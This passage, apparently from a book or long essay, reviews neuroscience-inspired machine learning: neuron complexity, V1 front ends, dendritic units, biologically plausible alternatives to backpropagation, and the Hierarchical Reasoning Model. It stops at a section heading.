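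Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters to the behaviour of a whole neuron. They started from a detailed simulation of a large cell from the rat's cortex, with branching dendrites and a dozen kinds of ion channel. They fed it random patterns of input spikes, then trained deep networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when it would fire. The size of the smallest network that succeeded served as a measure of the neuron's complexity:

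| Simulated neuron | Network that matched it |
|---|---|
| Simple integrate-and-fire neuron | 1 hidden unit |
| Cortical neuron without NMDA receptors | 1 hidden layer of 128 units |
| Cortical neuron with NMDA receptors | 7 layers with 128 channels each |

The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers for the full neuron. The fits with and without NMDA receptors were about equally good. In both cases, for a random millisecond with a spike and a random one without, the network gives the first a higher spike probability about 99% of the time.

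Beniaguev and colleagues warned that the seven layers were an upper bound, because a smaller network of a different kind might work as well. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) matched the same simulated cell with about 53,000 parameters, compared with about 10 million in the seven-layer network. A version that first groups neighbouring synapses into branches needed only about 8,000.

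The difference is mostly in how the models handle time. The seven-layer network has no memory, so it must examine a long stretch of past input at every step. The newer model, called ELM, has a set of memory units, each of which fades at its own rate. In a simplified form, the memories update by

$$m_t = \lambda\,m_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,f(s_t, m_{t-1}), \qquad \lambda = e^{-\Delta t/\tau},$$

where $s_t$ is the current input, $f$ is a small neural network, and $\tau$ sets how slowly a memory fades. With $\tau$ at 25 milliseconds, a memory keeps 96% of its value from one millisecond to the next and 37% after 25 milliseconds.

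Spieler and colleagues then removed parts of their model. An accurate fit took about 20 memory units, many more than simple neuron models usually have, and the fit got much worse without the hidden layer in $f$. These results are more useful to an engineer than the number seven because they suggest that a cortical neuron's behaviour depends on several slowly fading memories and a nonlinear way of combining inputs, both of which a program can have without simulating ion channels.

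The comparison with and without NMDA receptors is probably more reliable than the absolute depth, because the same researchers searched for both networks in similar ways. It shows that NMDA receptors account for much of the complexity of this neuron's response to its inputs, but not that the complexity is useful, since the input spikes were random and the neuron had no task. Reproducing a table of random numbers would also take a large network. Some of the complexity could be incidental, like that of the crustacean neurons in Byrnes's example.

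A neuron also cannot learn everything that a seven-layer network can. Beniaguev and colleagues note that only the first layer of the equivalent network corresponds to synapses that change with experience. The later layers represent the fixed physics of the cell. A network of such neurons is an interesting architecture to try, but each neuron would have only one layer of trainable weights.

To test whether the neuron's complexity is useful, Spieler and colleagues tried their model on Pathfinder-X, a task in which a network reads an image as a sequence of about 16,000 pixels and decides whether a path joins two dots. The model scored over 70%, while many transformers learned nothing. But S4, a state-space model that engineers developed from the mathematics of signals and control, had already done considerably better. Slowly fading memories seem valuable for long sequences, but engineers had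 built them without copying a cortical neuron.

### Adding a simulated visual cortex

Networks that recognize objects in clean photographs often fail on noisy, blurred or foggy ones that people find easy. In 2020, Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues tried to make networks more robust by placing a simulated primary visual cortex in front of a standard convolutional network. The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first part of the cortex to process most signals from the eyes. In the combined network, called VOneNet, training changes only the standard part.

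The simulated V1 has three stages. It starts with a bank of filters, each a patch of stripes that fades toward the edges:

$$g(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2}{2\sigma_x^2} - \frac{y^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right)\cos(2\pi f x + \phi).$$

Here $f$ is the number of stripes per unit of distance, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ set the size of the patch, and $\phi$ shifts the stripes. Rotating the pattern gives filters for other angles. The next stage imitates simple cells by keeping only positive responses, and complex cells by combining two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. If the filters' responses are $a$ and $b$, the complex cell's response is proportional to $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, which hardly changes when the stripes in the image shift. The last stage adds random noise, since real neurons don't respond identically each time.

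Dapello and colleagues also copied a less obvious detail, the distribution of filter sizes and stripe widths. They drew these values from measurements of V1 neurons in primates instead of spreading them evenly over all possible values. The resulting networks were more accurate on noisy images.

Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, tested this detail separately by removing the noise stage and training the networks on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Accuracy on clean images fell, but VOneNet was still 7.85% more accurate than the standard network on corrupted images, a relative gain that would turn an accuracy of 20% into about 21.6%. The noise stage therefore can't be responsible for the entire benefit.

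They then replaced the biological values with values drawn evenly from the same range. The new version did worse than the biological one on all 15 types of corruption, and its accuracy on corrupted images was 8.72% lower. This eliminated the advantage over the standard network, so filters that looked like V1 neurons were not enough to produce it.

Barbulescu and colleagues traced the difference to filters with very fine stripes and very small patches. These filters respond strongly, and the evenly drawn version contains many of them, while primates have almost none. The standard network behind the filters learned similar weights for similar filters in both versions. The small, fine-striped filters had a large influence on the result in the evenly drawn version simply because there were many of them and they responded strongly.

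The word "necessary" in the paper's title is too strong, though. The evenly drawn version changed two things at once, because it also broke the link between stripe width and patch size found in real neurons. An even spread is also only one alternative to the biological values. An engineer could leave out the small, fine-striped filters, or let training choose the distribution, and might do as well or better. The experiment shows that the choice of filters matters and that primate neurons are a good source for that choice.

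*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) extends the idea to processing that happens before signals reach the cortex. A front end that imitates this processing also made a standard network more robust, which is some evidence that early vision processes images in ways that help with corruption. But training on distorted images can also make a network more robust, without any simulated neurons, so a fair test of a front end would compare it with that method.

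### Adding dendrites

Researchers often propose adding dendrites to artificial networks because ordinary units have nothing like them. In *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*, Chavlis and Poirazi (2024; journal version 2025) copied two features of dendrites. Each artificial dendrite receives only 16 pixels of the image and connects to only one cell body. The dendrite adds up its inputs and applies a nonlinear function, and the cell body does the same with the outputs of its dendrites.

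This wiring needs far fewer weights. A fully connected network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 2,048 and 512 units, and 10 outputs has 784 × 2,048 + 2,048 × 512 + 512 × 10 = 2,659,328 weights. If the first hidden layer consists of dendrites and the second of cell bodies, the network has 2,048 × 16 + 2,048 + 512 × 10 = 39,936 weights, about 67 times fewer.

Chavlis and Poirazi compared the best accuracy of each design on five sets of images, in percent:

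| Images | Ordinary network | Dendrites that see a small patch | Dendrites that see everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.0 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| Clothing | 89.3 | 90.3 | 90.2 |
| Japanese characters | 91.6 | 91.9 | 90.6 |
| Letters and digits | 83.4 | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.1 | 57.0 | 60.1 |

Most of the gains in accuracy are small, but dendritic networks with restricted inputs matched the best ordinary network while using ten to a thousand times fewer parameters. They also did better when each batch of training images came from a single class, which encourages forgetting. In that setting, the dendritic network with small patches scored 59.7% on the clothing images, compared with 28.5% for the ordinary network.

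The baseline is weak, however. Every unit in the ordinary network's first layer receives the whole image, a design engineers stopped using for photographs long ago. The convolutional network that Pogodin and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 scored 88.3%, and even their locally connected one scored 80.9%. Each training step was also slower despite the smaller number of parameters, because the software computed all the connections and then set the missing ones to zero.

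The benefit could come from dendrites or simply from having fewer connections. Chavlis and Poirazi also tested networks with equally sparse but random connections between the hidden layers. When these networks sampled the image the same way as the dendritic ones, much of the difference disappeared, although the dendritic networks stayed somewhat more efficient.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), including Poirazi, went further in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*. They replaced the units of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, with dendritic ones and held the total number of weights constant. For example, a layer of 8 ordinary units with 8 inputs each has 64 weights, the same number as a layer of 4 units with 4 dendrites each and 4 inputs per dendrite (4 × 4 × 4 = 64). In general, a layer whose units have $K$ dendrites can have only $1/\sqrt{K}$ as many units for the same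 number of weights.

On ImageNet, the dendritic networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones of the same size, as long as they had at least a quarter as many units as the standard ResNet-18. The same was true after Wu and colleagues pruned 85% of the weights. Dendrites added little to what a network could learn, and Wu and colleagues attribute the larger gains in earlier work mostly to sparse connections.

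They found a different advantage, which is that a layer with dendrites has fewer units and so sends fewer numbers to the next layer. With 16 dendrites per unit, it sends a quarter as many. This could save a lot of energy, because fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them, according to figures that Wu and colleagues cite. The saving depends on the hardware and on how well the software keeps each unit's dendrites together.

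Chavlis and Poirazi presented dendrites as a better way to learn. After the 2026 experiments, they look more like a good way to reduce wiring, which is a problem for large chips as well as brains. An engineer with a small network and plenty of memory bandwidth has less reason to copy them.

Dendrites may still help with other tasks. In *Avoiding Catastrophe*, Iyer and colleagues (2022) had a single network learn several tasks by trial and error. Their network with dendrites and sparse activity far outperformed an ordinary one with 500,000 more parameters. They argue that the ordinary network suffered from interference between tasks, which adding units doesn't fix. Because the experiment changed both the dendrites and the sparseness, it doesn't show how much the dendrites contributed, but it is a reason not to judge them on image recognition alone.

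### The same detail in different networks

A detail can be useful in one network and useless in another. Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026) showed this for receptive fields in *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*. They built networks of ELM neurons, each with a fixed number of inputs. In some networks, each neuron's inputs came from a restricted region, such as neighbouring sound frequencies for recognizing spoken digits, while in others they came from random places.

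Restricted inputs improved accuracy on spoken digits at every network size tested. The advantage disappeared when Adorante and colleagues first scrambled the order of the frequencies, so that each neuron had as many inputs as before but no longer neighbouring ones. Restricting each neuron to a single direction of motion improved recognition of gestures, but not of objects that all moved in the same way, while restricting each neuron to a patch of the image helped with the objects but not the gestures. Receptive fields are useful when they reflect something about the task, and having fewer connections doesn't provide the same benefit by itself.

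The advantage also shrank as the neurons became more capable. When Adorante and colleagues gave each neuron more memory units, the networks with random inputs caught up on spoken digits and came closer on gestures. A detail that helps a small network of simple units may therefore be unnecessary in a larger or more powerful one. Similarly, vision transformers with enough data can do without most of the local wiring.

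More complex neurons aren't always better either. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) finds that adding neurons and making each neuron more complex both improve performance when the number of parameters isn't limited. When that number is fixed, the best network is somewhere between many simple neurons and a few complex ones. Copying the full complexity of a cortical neuron would use parameters that might improve performance more if they went to additional neurons.

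### A procedure for choosing details

These cases suggest the following order of work:

1. Write down what the detail is supposed to do for the machine, and choose a measurement for it. "More like V1" is not a purpose, but "more accurate on foggy photographs" is.
2. Set aside details that only help with a limit the machine doesn't have. The sleep phase is one, because a computer can copy weights.
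3. Build the simplest version of the idea that could work, and tune it properly. Start with the steps of the algorithm and leave out the cells.
4. Add the disputed details one at a time, keeping the number of parameters fixed. For each, also try a scrambled version that has the same size but lacks the structure that is supposed to help.
5. Contradict each detail that survives. Replace it with whatever is most convenient for the machine, as Fukushima did with identical filters, and keep the replacement if it does as well.
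6. Repeat the comparison on a larger network and a harder task before relying on the result.

Details can depend on one another, so testing them one at a time will miss some that only help in combination. Stripe width and patch size are correlated in real neurons, for example, and sampling them separately for VOneNet produced filters that are rare in primates. If two details are closely linked in the biology, it makes sense to add or remove them together as well as separately.

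If a model keeps too much biology, a scrambled or simplified version will usually work just as well. Another warning sign is that the model fits brain recordings better but performs its task worse. Pogodin and colleagues' network without weight sharing matched V1 recordings more closely than the convolutional network did, but it recognized far fewer photographs. That may be a good trade for a neuroscientist, but an engineer gains nothing from it. A third warning sign is that the model depends on special hardware, as spiking networks did.

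Keeping too little detail is harder to notice, because the machine may work well for other reasons. The clearest sign is that the benefit seen in the brain, or in a more faithful model, doesn't appear. For example, VOneNet with evenly drawn filters had V1-like filters but none of the extra robustness. It is then worth putting details back, starting with those that affect what the system represents, before concluding that the idea doesn't transfer. If the remaining description, such as "many simple units working in parallel", would fit almost any network, there is probably no specific idea left to test.

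## When the brain seems to rule an algorithm out: backpropagation

Unlike convolution, which contradicts one fact about the visual cortex, backpropagation contradicts several facts about neurons. It still trains nearly every deep network in use, including the leading language models. It is the standard method of credit assignment, which means working out how much each connection contributed to an error. Since the late 1980s, neuroscientists have objected that a brain couldn't carry it out. If they are right, the brain must learn in some other way, but that doesn't settle whether engineers should look for another method too.

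### Deriving the method

Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus to a network. In a network with two layers of weights, the first layer, $W_1$, turns the input $x$ into a sum for each hidden unit, $a = W_1x$. Each hidden unit applies an activation function $f$ to its sum, so $h = f(a)$, and the second layer gives the output, $y = W_2h$. If the correct output is $t$, the output error is $e = t - y$, and the loss $L$ is half the sum of the squared errors.

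Output weights are easy to correct. Raising the weight from hidden unit $j$ to output $k$ by a small amount raises that output by $h_j$ times that amount, which lowers the loss by $e_kh_j$ times that amount. The weight should therefore change in proportion to $e_kh_j$.

A hidden weight affects the loss by a longer path. Raising the weight from input $i$ to hidden unit $j$ raises the unit's sum by $x_i$ times as much. The slope of the activation function, $f'(a_j)$, determines how far the unit's activity then rises. The unit's output weights determine how far each output moves, and the output errors determine how much that lowers the loss. Multiplying along each path and adding up the paths gives

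$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial (W_1)_{ji}} = \Big(\sum_k (W_2)_{kj}\,e_k\Big)\, f'(a_j)\, x_i.$$

Everything before $x_i$ is the hidden unit's own error, $\delta_j$. For the whole hidden layer,

$$\delta = (W_2^{\top} e) \odot f'(a), \qquad \Delta W_2 = \eta\, e\,h^{\top}, \qquad \Delta W_1 = \eta\, \delta\, x^{\top},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. $W_2^{\top}$ is the transpose of $W_2$, the same weights with rows and columns swapped, so that they carry errors from the outputs back to the hidden units. In a deeper network, $\delta$ takes the place of $e$ for the layer below, and the calculation repeats down to the first layer.

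Suppose the input is 1, the target is 2, and three hidden units feed a single output. The usual activation function has a slope of 0 for a negative sum and 1 for a positive one.

| Hidden unit | Input weight | Sum | Activity | Slope | Output weight | Hidden error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The output is 2 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 1, so the output error is 1. Each hidden unit's error is its output weight times the output error times its slope. With $\eta$ at 0.1, the input weights become 1.2, 1.95 and −1, and the output weights become 2.1, −0.3 and 3. The new output is 2.1 × 1.2 − 0.3 × 1.95 = 1.935, so one step cuts the error from 1 to 0.065.

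Nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the network would give the same slopes, but a network with a million weights would need a million runs. Backpropagation gets all the slopes from one forward pass and one backward pass.

### The biological objections

Hidden unit 1 in the example has an error of 2 because its output weight is 2. In a brain, that weight would be the strength of a synapse at the far end of the neuron's axon, and the axon carries spikes toward that synapse, not back from it. Crick (1989), in *The recent excitement about neural networks*, wrote that most of the new networks were "unrealistic in important respects". He pointed out that backpropagation seems to need information to travel rapidly back along the axon from every synapse, according to *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016).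 Neurons transport substances back along their axons, but orders of magnitude more slowly than they send spikes forward.

A separate set of neurons could carry the errors back, but their synapses would need to match the strengths of the forward ones, even as learning changed those strengths. Stephen Grossberg named this the weight transport problem. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) adds that cortical neurons connect in both directions more often than chance would predict, but not always.

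Errors can also be negative, as for hidden unit 2, but a neuron can't fire a negative number of spikes. Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, treat this as a weaker objection. They worry more that backpropagation sends errors through the network without affecting its activity, whereas feedback connections in the brain do affect the activity of the neurons they reach.

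Backpropagation also has separate phases. The network computes its output, holds its activities fixed while the errors travel back, and only then changes its weights. Bartunov and colleagues knew of no evidence that straightforwardly supports such phases in the brain. An animal also has to keep seeing and moving while it learns. Backpropagation also needs a target, but nothing gives the brain the correct firing rates for its output neurons. Lillicrap and colleagues suggest that the brain could instead use mismatches between what it expects and what it perceives.

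These objections concern different levels:

| Objection | Level | What a computer does |
|---|---|---|
| The return path needs the forward weights | Implementation | Reads the same numbers from memory |
| Errors can be negative | Implementation | Stores a sign with each number |
| Errors must not disturb activity | Implementation | Keeps errors and activities in separate places |
| Forward and backward phases alternate | Algorithmic | Waits before taking the next input |
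| Something must supply a target | Computational | Uses labels, or the next word of a text |

The first three objections are about what neurons can do, and a computer doesn't share those limits. The objection about phases does concern the algorithm, but it matters only for a system that can't stop to learn, and a data centre can. Storing the activities until the errors arrive uses memory, which is a real drawback, but engineers can measure how much without knowing anything about neurons.

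Some objections have also turned out to be less serious than they looked. Biological neurons generally either excite or inhibit their targets, while an artificial unit can do both. According to Etter, networks with this biological restriction can train as efficiently as ordinary ones if inhibition centres and standardizes the excitatory signals.

### Random feedback

Lillicrap and colleagues found that the return path doesn't need the forward weights at all. Their method, feedback alignment, replaces the transposed output weights with a matrix $B$ of random numbers that never change:

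$$\delta = (B e) \odot f'(a).$$

Random feedback can still train the hidden units. In a linear network, feedback is useful whenever $e^{\top} W_2 B e$ is positive on average, which means that it points within 90 degrees of the direction given by backpropagation. Random feedback starts at about 90 degrees, where it is almost useless, but the angle then shrinks because the forward weights adapt to the feedback.

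A network with two linear hidden units shows how. Let the input and the target both be 1, let all the forward weights start at 0, and let the feedback weights be 0.5 and −1. The output is 0, so the error is 1. With a step size of 0.5, the two input weights become 0.25 and −0.5. The output weights don't change yet, because the hidden activities are 0. On the second step the error is still 1, but the hidden activities are now 0.25 and −0.5, so the output weights become 0.125 and −0.25, a quarter of the feedback weights. From then on, the random feedback points in the same direction as feedback through the output weights would.

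The match is only partial when the forward weights start at random values. In Lillicrap and colleagues' experiments, the angle never reached zero, but this hardly slowed learning. A network trained with feedback alignment misclassified 2.1% of handwritten digits, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation. When the researchers randomly removed half of the forward and half of the feedback connections, its error rate rose only to 2.4%.

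So credit assignment doesn't require exact weight transport, at least on easy tasks. Feedback alignment still sends signed errors along a separate path, so it answers only one of the objections.

### The ImageNet test

Handwritten digits are a poor test of credit assignment because many methods do well on them. Bartunov and colleagues therefore tried feedback alignment on harder images, along with several versions of target propagation, which sends desired activities backwards instead of errors. Each layer learns an approximate inverse $g$ of the layer above it. In difference target propagation, the target for layer $l$ is

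$$\hat h_l = h_l + g(\hat h_{l+1}) - g(h_{l+1}).$$

If the inverse turns the upper layer's current activity into 5 and its target into 6, the lower layer should raise its activity by 1. Subtracting 5 from 6 removes any error that the inverse adds equally to both.

The original version of this method still used backpropagation to set the target for the last hidden layer. Bartunov and colleagues also tested a simplified version that didn't. Most of their networks had the local connections of a convolutional network but not its shared weights, because a brain can't share weights. The table gives error rates on ImageNet, where random guessing among the 1,000 labels is wrong 99.9% of the time.

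| Learning rule | Wrong first guess | Right label missing from five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Difference target propagation, best version | 98.34% | 94.56% |
| Simplified difference target propagation | 99.28% | 97.15% |
| Feedback alignment | 93.08% | 82.54% |
| Backpropagation | 71.43% | 49.07% |
| Backpropagation with shared weights | 63.93% | 40.17% |

Target propagation did barely better than guessing, probably partly because a label carries little information about a particular photograph. With only 1,000 labels, the simplified version can send only 1,000 different targets down from the top, so two very different pictures labelled "dog" get the same target at that point. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, adding extra outputs that described the picture recovered much of the lost accuracy.

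The test was hard for every method. Even backpropagation with shared weights did far worse than AlexNet had in 2012, because the networks were small and lacked features that usually help. Engineers had also spent years finding designs and settings that suit backpropagation, and nobody had done the same for the alternatives. Bartunov and colleagues showed that good results on digits don't predict good results on photographs, but they thought it premature to conclude that target propagation couldn't work on ImageNet.

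### Errors as differences in activity

In 2020, Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and others proposed that the brain approximates backpropagation without sending errors as separate signals. On their account, feedback connections change neurons' activity, and the difference between a neuron's activity with and without feedback takes the place of the error.

Whittington and Bogacz explain the arithmetic behind an early model of this kind. Backpropagation changes an output weight in proportion to

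$$(t - y)\,h = t\,h - y\,h.$$

A synapse can make this change in two parts. It first weakens in proportion to the product of the two neurons' activities while the network makes its prediction, then strengthens in proportion to the same product once the output has moved to the target. If the prediction is 1, the target is 2 and the hidden activity is 2, the synapse loses 2 and then gains 4. The net change is 2, which is the error, 1, times the hidden activity. The output's activity is positive in both parts, but the net change can be negative, so the synapse can handle signed errors.

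The synapse still has to weaken at one time and strengthen at another, so it needs a signal to distinguish the two. Nobody knows whether the brain has such a signal, though brain rhythms might provide one. In a newer model, the output moves gradually to the target and synapses respond to its rate of change, but they still need a signal that a target is present.

Predictive coding represents errors as the gap between a layer's activity and the activity that another layer predicts. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, use the version in which each layer predicts the next, with an energy of

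$$E = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \lVert h_k - f_k(h_{k-1}) \rVert^2.$$

Standard training fixes the output at the target, lets the hidden activities settle until the energy is as low as possible, and then changes each weight using only the activity and the error at its two ends. For example, a chain with an input of 1, one hidden unit, one output, and weights of 1 and 2 has a hidden activity of 1 and an output of 2 when there is no target. If the target is 3, the hidden activity settles at 1.4. The hidden error is then 1.4 − 1 = 0.4, and the output error is 3 − 2 × 1.4 = 0.2. Backpropagation gives errors of 2 and 1, five times as large but in the same ratio.

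Equilibrium propagation pulls the output only slightly towards the target, then divides the resulting errors by the strength of the pull. With a strength of 0.01, the same chain gives about 1.90 and 0.95. Pushing the output away from the target with equal strength gives about 2.11 and 1.05. Averaging the two results gives 2.005 and 1.0025, almost exactly the errors of backpropagation. Kerjan and colleagues found that this two-sided version worked best.

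Both methods do without a separate error pathway, but in their usual form they still use each weight in both directions, so they do not solve the weight transport problem.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

Predictive coding has long worked poorly in deep networks. In *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025), the standard method's accuracy fell sharply as networks got deeper, but changing how errors and activities update brought it close to backpropagation's in networks of more than seven layers. *A Study of Hidden-State Optimization Order in Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) reports that changing the order in which hidden states are optimized raised predictive coding's accuracy on CIFAR-10 in a plain network from 41.67% to 51.44%, compared with 51.01% for backpropagation. In *μPC* (2025), Innocenti, Achour and Buckley trained networks of up to 128 layers by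 rescaling their parameters, though only on simple classification tasks.

Forward-only methods drop the backward pass. In Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm, each layer learns to respond strongly to real examples and weakly to corrupted ones, so no error has to pass between layers. Ghader, Kheradpisheh and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel–Class Assignment*, adapted the idea to convolutional networks. Each layer in their networks predicts the label separately and learns which of its filters should count towards which class. Mono-Forward also has every layer predict the label, but trains the layers one after another. Spyra and Dzwinel (2025), in *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation*, measured Mono-Forward's energy use on an A100 graphics chip.

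The table compares these methods with backpropagation and includes a 13-layer network from *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deeper Neural Network Architectures* (E P and Srinivasan, 2025).

| Method and source | Layers | Images | Accuracy | With backpropagation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive coding with equilibrium propagation (Kerjan and colleagues) | 10 | ImageNet | 66.19% | 67.65% | 18 days, against 36 hours |
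| Equilibrium propagation (E P and Srinivasan) | 13 | CIFAR-10 | 93.92% | 93.78% | 22% more memory |
| Equilibrium propagation (E P and Srinivasan) | 13 | CIFAR-100 | 71.05% | 75.12% | |
| Forward-only convolution (Ghader and colleagues) | 17 | Tiny ImageNet | 49.87% | 61.8% | |
| Mono-Forward (Spyra and Dzwinel) | 3 hidden | CIFAR-10 | 61.36% | 62.47% | 19.9% less energy |
| Mono-Forward (Spyra and Dzwinel) | 3 hidden | CIFAR-100 | 32.92% | 32.90% | 12.5% less energy |

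The most impressive result is on ImageNet, where the right label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 13.23% of photographs, compared with 12.20% for backpropagation and 15.3% for AlexNet. This shows that rules based on differences in activity can learn from photographs, although it doesn't repeat the 2018 test, because this network shares weights across positions.

They train slowly. Kerjan and colleagues' network has to settle twice for every batch of images, with ten rounds each time. Training it took 12 times as long as backpropagation on the same type of chip. A version that settles only once took 10 days to train and missed 14.02% of images. Kerjan and colleagues say their code could probably run faster. E P and Srinivasan's network needs 220 rounds of settling for each batch.

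Removing the backward pass doesn't save energy by itself either. In Spyra and Dzwinel's measurements, Forward-Forward used 4.1 to 6.3 times as much energy as backpropagation. Mono-Forward did save energy, but on small, fully connected networks that kept the chip busy only 11.5% of the time with backpropagation and 6% with Mono-Forward. A large model keeps its chips much busier, so the saving might not carry over. The comparison also held the number of passes through the data fixed. When Mono-Forward trained until it stopped improving, it beat backpropagation by 3.90 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.04 on CIFAR-100, but it needed 3.5 to 4.5 times as many passes, and the extra passes use far more energy than the method saves.

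### What follows for machines and for brains

Biological implausibility is weak evidence against an engineering method. Natural selection could only favour procedures that neurons can carry out, so if the brain doesn't use backpropagation, the reason may be that axons carry signals in only one direction. An engineer can't infer from that how well the method works on a chip that can read its weights from memory.

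Engineering success is also weak evidence about the brain. Backpropagation has shown that following the slope of a loss through many layers is enough to learn vision and language, which makes it more reasonable to look for something similar in the cortex. *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026) shows that, with suitable scaling, the slopes from predictive coding approach those from backpropagation in networks much wider than they are deep. The brain is such a network, so it could learn this way, but the result does not show that it does.

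Networks can resemble the brain whether or not error signals pass between their levels during learning, so the resemblance doesn't reveal which kind of learning the brain uses. *Local learning is all you need* (Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig, 2026) compared several versions of a predictive network with brain scans of people looking at 515 photographs. The version that confined error signals to one level at a time resembled the visual cortex more closely than two standard networks in 7 of 14 comparisons, and less closely in none. Two versions that let errors pass between levels resembled it more closely than the standard networks in 16 of 28 comparisons, and less closely in two. Two other versions, closer to classic predictive coding, subtract the prediction from the input, and they resembled the cortex less closely than the standard networks in 21 of 28 comparisons.

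Failure on hard tasks is a little more informative. Bartunov and colleagues argue that people learn many things evolution never prepared them for, so a serious candidate for the brain's learning rule should be able to learn hard tasks too. This seems right, but a candidate may fail because nobody has found the right settings, or because the brain adds something the model lacks.

### When a local rule is worth adopting

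A local rule changes each weight using only information available at that connection or in its layer. The more closely such a rule approximates the slopes that backpropagation computes, the less reason there is to expect better accuracy, because it changes the weights in nearly the same way. The main reasons to adopt one would then be that it uses fewer resources or suits hardware on which backpropagation is awkward to run.

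On ordinary chips, the most promising gains are lower memory use and more parallel work. Backpropagation has to keep every layer's activities until the errors return, while Mono-Forward keeps only those of the layer it is training. This cut peak memory by about a quarter in Spyra and Dzwinel's larger networks. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) points out that backpropagation can't update all its layers in parallel, because each has to wait for the error from the layer above. A rule without this wait could make it more efficient to spread a very deep network over many chips. It would have to match the accuracy of properly tuned backpropagation in less total time or energy, counting the extra passes. It would also have to do so on large models, since most of these comparisons used small images and none trained a large language model.

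Physical learning machines could avoid most of the computation that makes settling slow on a graphics chip. In a network of resistors, for example, the currents settle by themselves. Equilibrium propagation suits such devices because it needs only the settled states. Researchers have built a few, though only at very small scales, and Kerjan and colleagues say it is unclear whether predictive coding networks could run efficiently on such hardware. Even a rule that loses a few points of accuracy could be a good choice for a sensor that has to keep learning on a small battery, if its chip has no practical way to send errors back.

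## Fourth step: test whether the borrowed idea caused the gain

A machine that uses an idea from the brain can outperform others for reasons unrelated to the idea. It may do more computation or train on better data, or its designers may have put more work into it. Researchers have tried to tell these explanations apart for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has a built-in structure modelled on the cortex, and for navigation networks in which a pattern also found in the brain appeared during training.

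### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a small puzzle-solving network that the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence released in June 2025. Its design, described in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), is based on three observations about the brain. Higher areas of the cortex combine information over longer periods than lower areas. Different levels also run at different speeds, as with slow theta waves (4 to 8 cycles a second) and fast gamma waves (30 to 100). Finally, feedback connections let the brain refine its representations repeatedly.

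HRM has a fast module and a slow module, each a four-layer transformer. The fast module updates its state $z_L$ at every step, and the slow module updates its state $z_H$ once every $T$ steps:

$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L, z_H, x), \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H, z_L),$$

where $x$ is the puzzle. Wang and colleagues describe the slow module as an abstract planner and the fast one as handling detailed computation. With the usual settings, the order is fast, fast, slow, fast, fast, slow, which makes six runs of four layers, or 24 layers in all. HRM then reads its answer from $z_H$.

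An outer loop repeats this process up to 16 times, starting each round from the states the previous round reached. During training, HRM compares its answer with the correct one after every round and adjusts its weights. It passes errors back through only the last run of each module, which saves memory. Wang and colleagues also defended this shortcut as more biologically plausible, because a brain is unlikely to store its whole history of activity for learning.

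HRM has 27 million parameters and was trained from scratch on about 1,000 examples of each kind of puzzle. Its best-known results are on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle has two or three example pairs of grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver gets two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. HRM solved 40.3% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 5.0% in the harder ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-1, OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5%, and a plain transformer of HRM's size scored 21.0%.

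HRM differed from the plain transformer in both its two-module hierarchy and its adaptive halting, so we can't tell from the gap between 21.0% and 40.3% which of them helped.

Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with the mouse cortex, using the participation ratio, which measures how many independent directions a network's activity spreads over:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

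Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activity in direction $i$. Four equal variances give a ratio of 4, while a single dominant one gives about 1. After training, the slow module had a ratio of 90 and the fast module 30. In mice, higher areas also have larger ratios, about 2.25 times those of lower areas. An untrained HRM had ratios of 41 and 42, so the difference came from training. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that this evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that the difference helps HRM solve problems.

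### What produced HRM's scores

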